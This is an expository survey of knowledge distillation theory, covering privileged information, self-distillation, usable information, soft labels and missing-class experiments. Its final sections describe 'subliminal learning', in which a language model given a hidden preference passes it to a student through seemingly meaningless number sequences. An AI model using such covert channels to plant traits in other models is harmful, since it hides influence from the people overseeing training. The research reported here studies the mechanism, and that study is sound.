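The simplest exception is a teacher trained on a different sample. In the three-point example, a teacher that had also trained on (3, 0), labelled "positive", could pass that label on to its student. The extra data may also come from a related task. In one experiment in *Quantifying Knowledge Distillation Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Dissanayake, Hamman and colleagues, 2024), the teacher learned from the general photographs in ImageNet and the student from bird pictures.

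Extra inputs without labels help only under certain conditions. Lopez-Paz and colleagues borrow from research on causality the principle that the distribution of a cause often contains no information about how it produces its effects. If the inputs cause the labels, a teacher's extra information about the distribution of inputs doesn't help the student. It may help if the labels cause the inputs, as when the digit a writer has in mind determines the shape on the page.

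A teacher's design can also contain knowledge. For example, an engineer who builds an invariance into a network rules out many hypotheses before training starts. This helps a student only if the student's own design lacks the same knowledge. Much of this knowledge also came from data, since engineers tend to keep designs that worked on earlier problems.

Sometimes the designers know exactly how the training data were generated. *Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (Ding and Akoglu, 2026) uses a network that reads a table of examples and classifies further rows. Developers train such networks on artificial tables but normally discard what they know about the process behind each table. Ding and Akoglu trained their network to spot outliers in tables drawn from up to five bell-shaped clusters, and supplied the true centre and spread of each cluster as extra input during training. The network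 learned faster and reached a lower loss than one without this input, and it did better still when the input also included each point's cluster.

In these first tests, the network received the extra input at prediction time too, but that input isn't available for a new table of unknown origin. Another version had to reconstruct the cluster information from the table itself, and it performed about as well as the version that was given it.

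### Features that the student never sees

Training data often include information that will be missing when the classifier is in use. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, call this privileged information, and call the person or system that supplies it an "intelligent teacher". In one of their examples, a classifier must recognize cancer from biopsy images alone, during surgery, when there is no time to ask a pathologist. Pathologists' written reports on past images can be used in training. Each training example is then a triplet (x, x*, y) of image, report and label, while the finished classifier receives only x.

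Vapnik and Izmailov claim a large gain in learning speed. In standard theory, the bound on a classifier's error depends on whether some boundary in the chosen family separates the training classes perfectly. If one does, the bound shrinks in proportion to h/n, where n is the number of examples and h measures the family's flexibility. Otherwise it shrinks more slowly, in proportion to √(h/n). By their count, 320 examples at the faster rate do as much as 100,000 at the slower one.

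Their explanation uses support vector machines, which look for the boundary with the widest empty margin between the classes. If the classes overlap, the method gives each example a slack, the amount by which it may violate the margin. It then has to estimate both the boundary and n slacks from n examples. Vapnik and Izmailov show that a teacher who supplied the slacks of the best possible boundary would restore the fast rate. In the biopsy case, the slacks would show the student which images are borderline, so it would not bend the boundary to fit them.

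No real teacher knows these slacks. A simple function may still be able to predict them from a pathologist's report, and in that case most of the bound shrinks at the fast rate. The remaining term, the error of that function, normally shrinks at the slow rate, and it shrinks faster only if the privileged descriptions suit the task well. Vapnik and Izmailov call it a "guess" that a really intelligent teacher can find such descriptions. The theory therefore shows what a good enough teacher would achieve, but not whether a given set of reports is good enough.

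Lopez-Paz and colleagues turned the idea into a form of distillation. They train a teacher on the privileged features x*, compute its soft labels, and train a student on the ordinary features x with both kinds of label. Ordinary distillation is the case where x* = x. Leaving out constants, they compare two bounds on the student's excess error:

with a teacher: (F_S + F_T)/nʳ + ε_T + ε_L

without a teacher: F_S/√n + ε_S.

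F_S and F_T measure the flexibility of the student and the teacher. The ε terms are errors that remain however large the sample is. ε_T arises because the teacher cannot represent the truth exactly, ε_S because the student cannot, and ε_L because the student cannot represent the teacher exactly. The exponent r, between ½ and 1, is the rate at which the student learns from the teacher.

Suppose F_S = 10, F_T = 2 and n = 10,000, with the ε terms set to zero. The bound is 0.10 without a teacher. With a teacher, it is 0.12 if r = ½ and 0.012 if r = ¾, so whether the teacher improves the bound depends mostly on r. Lopez-Paz and colleagues believe that r generally exceeds ½, because a soft label contains more information than a hard one. This is plausible if the teacher has seen privileged features. If it has seen only the student's sample, its soft labels add no information about the truth except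 what its design contributes.

In *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) consider the assumption about r too strong to rely on, and they repeated several of the original experiments. In one simulation with 50 features, the privileged feature was each input's exact position relative to the true boundary. With 200 training examples, the distilled student was right 95% of the time and an independent student 87%. The advantage disappeared as the independent student's accuracy rose to 92% with 500 examples, 94% with 1,000 and 95% with 2,000. The privileged feature was also unrealistically informative, since 50 such positions are generally enough to calculate the boundary.

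In another experiment, the teacher saw full images of handwritten digits and the student saw versions reduced to 7 by 7 pixels. The gap closed when Provodin and colleagues trained the models for longer. They also tested current methods on four real datasets from areas including e-commerce, healthcare and aeronautics, and none beat a model without privileged features. These results do not rule out gains in small samples, where Lopez-Paz and colleagues expected the teacher to help most. But if the independent student is undertrained, researchers can easily credit the teacher with gains that longer training alone would produce.

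Privileged features can be informative without helping the student. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the potential of such features from the benefit that remains when the student has to work without them. It estimates the potential by averaging exp(−κ · training error) over a prior on classifiers, where κ is a positive constant. The average is high when a large share of the prior fits the sample well. If the privileged features raise this average, the theory gives a tighter bound on the error of a classifier that keeps using them.

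The calculation needs only training data, and in two kinds of test problem it tracked the actual gain on new data as the quality of the privileged features varied. It cannot guarantee that gain, because the method of transfer may lose the information. For example, a bad method could map every teacher to the same student. A natural method is to average the teacher's answers over the values the privileged features could take, given what the student sees.

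### Choosing the examples

A teacher who knows the truth can also convey information through the choice of examples. Suppose an unknown concept is an interval of whole numbers between 1 and 10, and a learner is told that 3 and 7 are positive. The lower end may be 1, 2 or 3 and the upper end 7, 8, 9 or 10, so 12 intervals fit. If somebody picked 3 and 7 arbitrarily and then looked up their labels, all 12 remain equally probable, at about 0.08 each. If the learner knows that the teacher always shows the endpoints, the same examples and labels leave only the interval from 3 to 7.

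A classifier's usual likelihood ignores how the inputs were chosen, but a learner that also models this choice can distinguish between hypotheses that fit the labels equally well. Even a random choice of two numbers is informative if both come from inside the interval. The pair 3 and 7 is one of 10 possible pairs if the interval runs from 3 to 7, but one of 45 if it runs from 1 to 10. With equal priors, accounting for this raises the probability that the interval is 3 to 7 from 0.08 to 0.18.

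Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, model a teacher who chooses examples to help and a learner who takes this into account:

P_teacher(D | h) ∝ P_learner(h | D)^α

P_learner(h | D) ∝ P_teacher(D | h) · P(h).

The teacher prefers examples that make the true hypothesis h probable for the learner, and α sets the strength of this preference. The learner applies Bayes' rule, using the probability that the teacher would choose those examples as the likelihood. Each formula contains the other, so the teacher and learner can reason about each other recursively.

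One round is enough to produce the endpoint rule. Suppose the teacher must show two different numbers from the interval 3 to 7, and imagines a learner who treats them as arbitrary. Showing 3 and 7 leaves this learner with 12 candidate intervals, fewer than any other pair, while showing 4 and 6 leaves 20. At α = 1, the teacher shows the endpoints somewhat more often than any other pair, and a learner who allows for this gives 3 to 7 a probability of 0.25. As α grows, the teacher shows the endpoints almost every time, and the probability approaches 1. The teacher and learner do not have to agree on the rule in advance. In three experiments, Shafto and colleagues found that the model fitted people's behaviour well for concepts based on rules, prototypes and causes.

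*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) defines a related measure, the teaching dimension, for learners who make no such assumptions about the teacher. The teaching dimension of a class of concepts is the number of labelled examples a teacher needs to rule out every alternative to a concept, for whichever concept in the class needs the most. Teaching the interval from 3 to 7 takes four examples, with 3 and 7 labelled positive and 2 and 8 labelled negative. If the teacher leaves out any one of them, an interval one number longer or shorter also fits. No interval within 1 to 10 needs more than four, so the teaching dimension is 4. The learner who expects a helpful teacher needed only two.

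The gap can be much wider if the concept may also be empty. The teacher then has to show all ten numbers as negative to rule out the ten single-number intervals. But a learner who expects a positive example whenever one exists could infer the empty concept from one negative example.

Such expectations are risky. If 3 and 7 were chosen arbitrarily, a learner who assumes they are endpoints becomes certain of an interval that, with equal priors, is wrong 11 times out of 12. A network trained with the distillation loss avoids this mistake because it doesn't model how the teacher chose the examples. But it also can't learn from that choice, so well-chosen examples help it only through their labels.

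### Self-distillation

In self-distillation, the teacher and the student have the same architecture and training sample. By the accounting argument, the student can learn nothing new about the truth, yet it often classifies new data better than its teacher. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) explains how this can happen in kernel regression, a method that fits a smooth function to data.

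Such a fit is a sum of patterns, some smooth and some jagged. It keeps a fraction d/(c + d) of each pattern in the training values, where d is large for the patterns the method favours, usually the smooth ones. The constant c depends on how closely the fit has to follow the data. In self-distillation, the fitted values become the targets for the next fit, so the fractions for each pattern multiply.

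If a favoured pattern has d = 1, a disfavoured one has d = 0.1, and c stays at 0.1, the first fit retains 91% of the favoured pattern and 50% of the disfavoured one. A second round leaves 83% and 25%, and a third leaves 75% and 12.5%. If the favoured pattern is mostly signal and the other mostly noise, the early rounds remove more noise than signal. Later rounds remove too much of every pattern, and the fit eventually collapses to zero.

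A single looser fit, with a larger c, would weaken the favoured pattern more for the same reduction in the disfavoured one. Reducing the disfavoured pattern to 25% in one fit would require a c of 0.3, and the favoured pattern would then fall to 77% instead of 83%. To check this difference in neural networks, Mobahi and colleagues compared self-distilled networks with ordinary ones whose training they had stopped at the same loss, and the two kinds performed differently on new data. In image classification, accuracy on new pictures rose over the first rounds of self-distillation and then declined, as the theory predicts.

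This does not contradict the data-processing inequality. Mobahi and colleagues prove that ordinary fitting, done once on the original labels, would give the same function if it used a different kernel, the formula that sets how similar the method takes any two inputs to be. Kernel regression gives the same predictions as a Bayesian average under a prior over functions that the kernel defines. Self-distillation therefore changes the student's inductive bias without adding to its evidence. The new kernel depends on the labels through c, so nobody could have stated it as a prior before seeing the sample. Zhang and Sabuncu, who later described the teacher as smoothing each example's label differently, also attribute the gain to a change in bias.

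A student with the right prior would gain nothing from self-distillation. In kernel regression, if the kernel and c match the process that generated the data, the first fit has the smallest possible expected squared error, and another round can only increase it. An improvement from self-distillation therefore suggests that the original bias was not ideal for the problem.

### Learners with limited computation

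The accounting argument leaves out the computation needed to use data. For a learner with limited computation, processed data can be more useful than the original. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. It contains all the information in the original text, but a reader who cannot break the code learns nothing from it. Decryption adds no information in the classical sense, but it lets this reader understand the message.

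Their measure restricts the learner to a set V of permitted predictors. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average cross-entropy with the correct label Y that any predictor in V can achieve with X as input. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest that any of them can achieve without an input. The usable information is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this equals the ordinary mutual information.

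Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the class is positive if exactly one of them is 1. The inputs determine the class, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But if V contains only linear classifiers, the best of them gives every input a probability of 0.5, and the usable information is zero. Adding the product x₁x₂ as a third feature raises the usable information to 1 bit, even though the product is calculated from the first two features, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones.

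Xu and colleagues describe such gains as violations of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) instead says that such a feature creates no information and only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is about words, since the inequality holds for ordinary mutual information but not for usable information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that usable information also depends on the learner's inductive bias and flexibility. The same teacher may therefore help one student and be redundant for another.

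In one real example, Ding and Akoglu gave their network simple statistics calculated from the table itself, such as the mean and variance of each column, instead of the true cluster centres. The network still learned faster and reached a lower loss than one without the statistics, though the true centres helped more. Unlike a teacher's answers, these statistics remain available at prediction time. A distilled student has only the raw input after training, so it can benefit only from what the processing helped it to learn.

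Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of what a limited learner can take from a dataset. They consider all programs that can predict the data within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimizes

length of the program + average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help.

The length of this program is the dataset's epiplexity, the amount of structure a learner with this much time can find. The remaining bits are the dataset's time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to that learner.

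Finzi and colleagues demonstrated the difference with cellular automata, rows of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. For each of three rules, they ran a row of 64 cells for 48 steps and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The models quickly learned to predict the result under rule 15 but made no progress under rule 30. Under rule 54, they kept improving as training went on, which indicates high epiplexity. All three rules are equally short, so a learner with unlimited time could run them and would not need the structure that the models found under rule 54. Finzi and colleagues give a similar account of AlphaZero, which learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules alone. The rules and the training program are short, but the trained network holds megabytes of information about good play.

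A teacher's training is also a long computation on a sample, and a small student may not be able to repeat it. In one of Finzi and colleagues' methods for estimating epiplexity, a student trains on data generated by a teacher. At each step, the method counts roughly KL(teacher ‖ student) bits, the same divergence that appears in the distillation loss. The total estimates how much information training has put into the student.

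This explanation is most convincing for a small student with a large teacher. In self-distillation the teacher and student are the same size, and the change in inductive bias is enough to explain the gain. Epiplexity also counts structure whether or not it helps with the task, as Finzi and colleagues acknowledge.

### Measuring what a teacher has left to give

Dissanayake and colleagues tried to measure only the relevant part. Let Y be the correct label of a random input, and let T and S now stand for the internal features that the teacher and the student compute from that input. Partial information decomposition divides the information that T and S together hold about Y into four parts: information unique to the teacher, information unique to the student, redundant information that both have, and synergistic information that appears only when the two are combined. Dissanayake and colleagues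 call the teacher's unique information the knowledge left to distil, and the redundant information the knowledge already transferred. Their sum is I(Y; T), which stays constant because the teacher does not change.

Ordinary mutual information does not determine the four parts, so the method also defines the teacher's unique information as the smallest value of I(Y; T | S) among all joint distributions that preserve the relation between Y and T and between Y and S. This prevents synergy from counting as the teacher's own knowledge. For example, suppose the label is 50–50, S is a fair coin toss, and T records whether the coin matches the label. Neither S nor T alone predicts the label, though together they determine it. The teacher's unique information is then zero, as it should be, because T alone cannot predict the label.

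The decomposition also shows why a student should not simply copy its teacher's features. Suppose the label is positive 20% of the time, and the teacher has two features, the label itself and an unrelated fair coin toss. The label carries 0.72 bits and the coin 1 bit. A student with room for only one binary feature will copy the coin if it is trained to share as much information as possible with the teacher, but will copy the label if its training rewards redundant information about the label.

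Dissanayake and colleagues built a distillation method on this principle and compared it with an older one that maximizes the total information shared with the teacher. On CIFAR-10, the two did equally well with a trained teacher. With an untrained teacher, whose parameters were random, the older method's accuracy fell sharply, while the new method's stayed close to that of a student trained without a teacher. With a trained teacher, the measured unique information fell during distillation and the redundant information rose.

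Calculating the redundant information exactly takes too much computation to repeat during training, so the new method maximizes a lower bound. That bound relies on an assumption about the student's errors that Dissanayake and colleagues did not test. Calling redundant information "transferred" is also problematic. T and S both come from the same input, and the measure records only how much their information about the label overlaps, not how the student acquired it. An independent student that learned the same features from the labels alone would have the same overlap with the teacher, so only overlap beyond that student's can count as transfer.

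## How answers at known points fix the boundary elsewhere

A teacher's answers at the training inputs can determine how its student classifies other inputs. In the three-point example, the labels alone don't determine the class of (3, 0), but a teacher's probabilities at the same three points can.

### Solving the three-point example

Suppose the teacher's boundary is the sloping line. A linear teacher computes the score s = x₁ + 2x₂ − 2, which is zero on the boundary and above zero on the positive side. Its scores are −2 at (0, 0), −1 at (1, 0) and 2 at (0, 2). With two classes, the softmax function reduces to p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)), so the teacher's probabilities for "positive" are 0.12, 0.27 and 0.88.

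A linear student has the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, with three numbers to learn. If it matches the teacher's probabilities, it must also match the scores, because each probability corresponds to exactly one score, s = log(p/(1 − p)). The three points therefore give three equations:

b = −2

w₁ + b = −1

2w₂ + b = 2.

The only solution is w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2 and b = −2, which gives the teacher's boundary. At (3, 0) the student's score is 1, so it gives "positive" a probability of 0.73, although the teacher gave no answer there.

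The teacher's probabilities of 0.12 at (0, 0) and 0.27 at (1, 0) rule out the horizontal boundary. The points differ only in x₁, so a linear teacher with that boundary would have given both the same probability. Hard labels don't show this difference because both points are labeled negative. They require only that b < 0, w₁ + b < 0 and 2w₂ + b > 0, and both lines meet these conditions. A support vector machine trained on the hard labels would choose the horizontal line, which stays at a distance of 1 from every point, while the sloping line comes within 0.45 of (1, 0). This inductive bias toward a wide margin would lead it to the opposite answer from the teacher's at (3, 0).

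The difference can also be hard to see when the teacher is very confident. Multiplying all its scores by 10 does not move the boundary, but the probabilities become 0.000000002, 0.00005 and almost exactly 1. Rounded to three decimals, these are hard labels. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 10 restores the original probabilities.

Hinton and colleagues show that at a high temperature τ, distillation comes close to matching the teacher's scores directly. If the scores for each input average zero, the teacher's term pulls the student's score z for a class towards the teacher's score v with a gradient of about (z − v)/(Kτ²), where K is the number of classes. At lower temperatures, classes with very low scores affect training less, which can suit a student too small to copy everything. On handwritten digits, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best for students with 30 units in each hidden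 layer, while students with 300 or more did about equally well at any temperature above 8.

### Linear teachers in general

The same argument works for any number of features. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* that m + 1 suitably independent training points determine a linear teacher with m features. With two features, the three points must not lie on one line. If the sample were (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), the teacher's answers would give no information about the weight of x₂.

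In *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, Phuong and Lampert (2019) prove that gradient descent, the usual training method, gives the student exactly the teacher's weights if the student's weights start at zero and it trains on at least d random inputs, where d is the number of features. Their classifiers have no constant b. Including b would require one more input, because b can be treated as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1. They prove a similar result for networks with several linear layers.

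With fewer than d training inputs, infinitely many students match the teacher's answers. Gradient descent finds one of them, the projection of the teacher's weights onto the space that the training inputs span. Each training step changes the weights only by a combination of the training inputs, and the projection is the closest that such steps can get to the teacher's weights.

Suppose the sample in the three-point example lacks (1, 0). The remaining points, (0, 0) and (0, 2), both have x₁ = 0, so training leaves w₁ at its starting value of zero. The student ends with w₂ = 2 and b = −2, which makes its boundary the horizontal line. The student matches the teacher exactly at both points but disagrees with it at (3, 0).

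Phuong and Lampert also bound how often the student and teacher disagree on new inputs. Their bound depends on the angle between an input and the teacher's weight vector. Inputs on the boundary are at right angles to this vector, and those that point along it are the most informative. Let p(θ) be the probability that a random input makes an angle of at least θ with the line along which the vector lies. For n < d and any β between 0° and 90°, the expected rate of disagreement is at most

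p(β) + p(90° − β)ⁿ.

If no inputs make an angle of 75° or more and 80% make an angle of at least 15°, the bound after 20 examples is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. The formula does not include the number of features, so the bound would be the same with a thousand features or a million. But it requires inputs to be strongly aligned. When there are many features, inputs with no preferred direction are nearly at right angles to almost any given vector, and the bound is then of little use.

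An extra example also never increases the angle between the student's weights and the teacher's. This isn't guaranteed with hard labels, since a new label can turn the student's boundary away from the teacher's.

To test how much distillation depends on gradient descent, Phuong and Lampert distilled a linear classifier of the digits 0 and 1 using 100 images of 784 pixels each. They then added random components to the student's weights that left its answers on all 100 images unchanged. The student disagreed with the teacher more often on new images as these components grew larger. Even for linear models, the student's inductive bias has to determine whatever part of the boundary the teacher's answers don't.

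These results concern a student's agreement with its teacher rather than with the truth, so a student that recovers the teacher's boundary exactly also recovers every mistake in it.

### Why curved boundaries are harder

Exact recovery rests on the premise that the student's family of classifiers contains the teacher and little else that gives the same answers at the training points. A single curved term is enough to break it:

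s = x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 + c·x₁(x₁ − 1).

The new term is zero at all three training points because x₁ is always 0 or 1 there. At (3, 0) it equals 6c, so the score is 1 + 6c. The answer is "positive" if c = 0 and "negative" if c = −1, which gives a score of −5 and makes the boundary a parabola. If c is free, a student can therefore match a linear teacher perfectly at the training points and still give either answer at (3, 0).

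The argument also fails if the teacher is more flexible than the student. Suppose the teacher has c = −1 and the student is linear. The student again matches all three probabilities and recovers the sloping line, but it now classifies (3, 0) as positive while the teacher classifies it as negative, a disagreement that would not show up in the student's training loss.

More inputs can help. At (2, 0) the curved term equals 2c, so the teacher's answer there would determine c. A general quadratic score in two features has six coefficients, and the teacher's answers at six suitable points determine them. But neural networks often have more parameters than training examples, so counting equations is not enough to predict what they will do. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) note in *Why distillation helps* that a student could memorize the probabilities at its training inputs, which would not help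 it at other inputs. Whether a network does better depends on the inductive bias of its architecture and training, which has the same role as the base density in the Bayesian account.

Some evidence suggests that this bias is often close enough to the teacher's. Ojha and colleagues made small changes to photographs so that the teacher misclassified them, then tested students that had never trained on the altered photographs. When teacher and student were both convolutional networks, a common design for images, an independent student misclassified 44% of the photographs that the teacher got wrong, and distilled students misclassified 48–52%. In another pair of convolutional networks, both kinds of student were about equally likely to misclassify photographs altered to mislead an unrelated network, so distillation had not made the students more prone to such errors in general.

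The effect is modest, and it disappeared when the teacher was a transformer and the student was convolutional. The premise gives reason to expect this, since a student with such a different design may not easily learn a function close to its teacher's. Ojha and colleagues also report that students can learn a teacher's invariance to colour, and that their boundaries move closer to the teacher's even on styles of digit the students have never seen.

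### Less noisy targets

Soft labels also help at the known points themselves. If an input can belong to more than one class, its hard label is a single random draw. In *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) analyse an ideal teacher that instead gives the true probability of every class.

Suppose that 80% of pictures like a given one are cats and 20% are foxes, and that a student correctly gives "cat" a probability of 0.8. With hard labels, its loss is 0.22 when the label is "cat" and 1.61 when it is "fox", which gives an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.55. With the true probabilities as the target, the loss is always 0.50. Menon and colleagues prove that, for any fixed student, the average loss over a sample never varies more with true probabilities than with hard labels. Both targets give the same loss on average, so true probabilities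 help only by reducing this variation, which matters most in small samples. Their simulations with linear students showed this pattern.

The best teacher for reducing noise differs from the best teacher for recovering the boundary. If every input has one certain class, the true probabilities are all 0 or 1, so the ideal teacher described by Menon and colleagues gives hard labels and no longer reduces noise. In the three-point example, such a teacher could not convey the sloping line. The 0.27 at (1, 0) was useful because it showed how far the point was from the teacher's boundary, whether or not 27% of such points are really positive.

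Real teachers only approximate the true probabilities. For a student trained on N inputs, Menon and colleagues bound the expected squared gap between its distillation loss and its true expected loss by

V/N + C · (average distance between the teacher's and the true probabilities)².

V is the variance of the loss across inputs under the teacher's labels, and C is a constant. More inputs shrink the first term but not the second, so the teacher's errors eventually dominate. The proof assumes that the teacher and student learn from separate samples, which is often untrue. The result is only an upper limit, so a teacher with poor probabilities does not necessarily produce a poor student.

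Still, the bound helps explain why more accurate teachers sometimes produce worse students. On CIFAR-100, Menon and colleagues trained teachers with between 8 and 56 layers and distilled each into an 8-layer student. The teachers' accuracy kept rising with depth, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities for new pictures became less reliable. The 14-layer teacher produced the best student. In another test, they built teachers with the same accuracy but differently distorted probabilities, and the undistorted teacher produced the best student. Temperature can correct some of this distortion. A 32-layer teacher's probabilities were most accurate at a temperature of 2, and a 14-layer student did best at 3.

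In *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar analyze how noise in the labels affects training. Stochastic gradient descent updates the parameters using a few random examples at a time. If the student already gives "cat" the correct probability of 0.8, a "cat" label raises its score for cat in proportion to 0.2, and a "fox" label lowers it in proportion to 0.8. These changes cancel on average, but each one still moves the student away from the best parameters. A soft label of 0.8 matches the student's prediction, so it leaves the score unchanged.

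Morad and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the loss, a student trained on true probabilities gets ever closer to the best parameters, while the standard guarantee for hard labels includes an error proportional to the size of the training steps. The proof requires that the student can represent the true probabilities. A noisy teacher also leaves some error, and if its probabilities are noisy enough, hard labels are better.

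They recommend Bayesian teachers because averaging over many networks tends to give more reliable probabilities. They tested 12 pairs of teacher and student architectures on CIFAR-100. In every pair, a Bayesian teacher produced a more accurate student than an ordinary teacher did, by 0.8 to 4.3 percentage points. The largest gain came from a teacher that was itself only 0.3 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. In one pair, the student's accuracy also fluctuated about 30% less towards the end of training.

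Morad and colleagues also converted existing teachers into Bayesian ones by adding an approximate posterior around their trained parameters. This made the teachers slightly less accurate, but 11 of the 12 students improved, which supports the view that a teacher's probabilities matter more than its accuracy. Reduced noise may not be the whole explanation, because averaging many networks may also give the student a better boundary to copy.

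### A student that never saw a 3

Removing a whole class from a student's training data is a severe test of whether it can learn about inputs it has never seen. Hinton and colleagues did this with MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Their teacher made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller student distilled on all ten digits made 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The teacher still gave each remaining image a probability for all ten digits, including 3.

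The new student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set, so it recognized 87% of the threes without ever having seen one. Most of its errors arose because the constant it added to its score for 3, like b in the linear example, was far too low, as one might expect when 3 had never been the right answer in training. When Hinton and colleagues raised this constant by 3.5, the total fell to 109 errors, 14 of them on threes, so the student recognized 98.6% of the threes. Errors on the other nine digits rose from 73 to 95.

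Changing this constant cannot teach a network what a 3 looks like, because it raises the score for 3 by the same amount on every image. The student must already have learned which images look more like a 3, probably from the soft labels of digits that share strokes with a 3. The teacher gives 3 a higher probability on the 8s and 5s that look more like one.

Hinton and colleagues chose the constant 3.5 because it gave the best results on the test images, so the 98.6% is somewhat optimistic. An undated reproduction, cybertronai's *MNIST distillation with omitted digit "3"*, avoids this by choosing the constant so that the student's average probability for 3 matches the share of threes in the full training set, about 10%. This requires knowing how common threes are, but not which images show them. The student's accuracy on threes rose from 91.9% to 97.8%, slightly above the teacher's 97.4%.

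In a harder version, Hinton and colleagues trained the student only on 7s and 8s. It got 47.3% of the test images wrong, which included all ten digits. After they lowered the constants for 7 and 8 by 7.6, an amount again chosen on the test images, the error rate fell to 13.2%.

### Learning digits from noise

In the missing-digit test, the soft labels still contained a probability for the missing class. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues removed this source of information too. They gave a digit classifier auxiliary outputs in addition to its ten class outputs. These had no assigned meaning, and the teacher was not trained on them. They changed only because they depended on the same hidden layers as the class outputs.

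The student starts with the same random weights as the teacher did and learns only to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs. A version of the test in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) uses three auxiliary outputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and 60,000 images of random noise. The student sees no digits and no class probabilities. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the student in the original experiment still classified over 50% of the MNIST test images correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. When that study let the student adjust only the constants in its layers, accuracy stayed near 10%, so the information must pass through the connections between units.

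Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain this. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + v the teacher's weights after a small training step. For a given input, let J be the matrix that gives the rate at which each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jv. One gradient step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJv, where η is a small positive number. Multiplying this change by the teacher's own change gives

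v · (ηJᵀJv) = η‖Jv‖².

A squared length is never negative, so the student cannot move away from the teacher. For the same reason, a small enough step cannot increase the teacher's training loss. This holds for any input and any outputs, since these affect only J.

The proof requires the teacher and student to start with the same parameters, and a tiny network illustrates why. The network has one hidden value h = ax, a class score equal to h, and an auxiliary output uh, where u stays fixed. Both models start with a = 1 and u = 2, and training raises the teacher's a to 1.5. At x = 1, the teacher's auxiliary output is 3. The student can match it only by raising its own a to 1.5, which also gives it the teacher's class score. A student with u = −2 would have to change a to −1.5, which would give its class score the opposite sign.

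Starting the student from the same weights as the teacher can also make up for a missing training point. In the linear example without (1, 0), the weight of x₁ stayed at zero because neither remaining point could change it. Suppose instead that teacher and student had both started with w₁ = 1, and that the teacher's training had not changed this weight. The student would then recover the sloping line exactly from (0, 0) and (0, 2). A shared start works like a prior centred close to the teacher, so the teacher's answers need to supply only what changed during the teacher's training.

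The theorem covers only a single small step for each model, and it allows the student not to move towards the teacher at all. One author acknowledged in an online discussion that they would not have predicted their results from the theorem alone. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, extend the analysis to many training steps and argue that part of the alignment survives. In their analysis, the number of auxiliary outputs limits how many directions in the last hidden layer can carry the signal. They also explain that noise images work better than real ones because noise affects all the hidden features, while structured images may affect few of those that matter for digits.

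### When the starting weights differ

Li and colleagues conclude from their experiments that a shared start is a strict requirement in the digit test. Cloud and colleagues found a similar limit in language models. They instructed a model to love owls and had it generate number sequences. After training on these numbers, another copy of the model named owls as its favourite animal much more often. The effect disappeared when the student was a different model. For example, numbers from GPT-4.1 nano influenced GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5.

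Later work found that a shared start helps a lot in language models but is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo, whose developers had trained several versions with different starting weights or training data. They gave each teacher a preference for an animal, trained students on numbers the teacher generated, and compared them with control students trained on numbers from a model without that preference. They counted how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control did, and measured the size of the increase in those students.

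| Teacher and student | Pythia: students above every control | Pythia: median increase | OLMo: students above every control | OLMo: median increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Same starting weights, different data | 47% | 6.0 points | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Different starting weights, same data | 16% | 1.9 points | 48% | 3.4 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points | 37% | 2.5 points |

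For Pythia, "different data" means the same text in a different order, while for OLMo it means a different collection of text. Every count in the table is far above chance. In Pythia, sharing the starting weights made a large difference. In OLMo, sharing the training text mattered slightly more, and even pairs that shared neither showed some transfer.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation consistent with both patterns. The teacher and student need similar internal links between a preference and the numbers it makes more likely. If training on similar text doesn't produce such links, the models must start from nearly the same weights to have them. In a digit classifier with meaningless auxiliary outputs, no training data would lead two separate networks to the same links. Language models learn from broadly similar text, so some of their links may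 match.

Tang and colleagues also replaced the numbers in the training sequences with random draws that preserved only how often the teacher used each number. This retained 40–92% of the transfer between identical models in Pythia, but only 5–36% in four OLMo models. Number frequencies alone can therefore transmit some of the preference, and a student can learn them without sharing the teacher's starting weights.

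The strength of the effect also depends on how the student trains. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found transfer in larger chat models when they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them, but not when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a student trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before training. When the prompt left out the standard instruction that had preceded every training example, the student mentioned wolves in only 13%.

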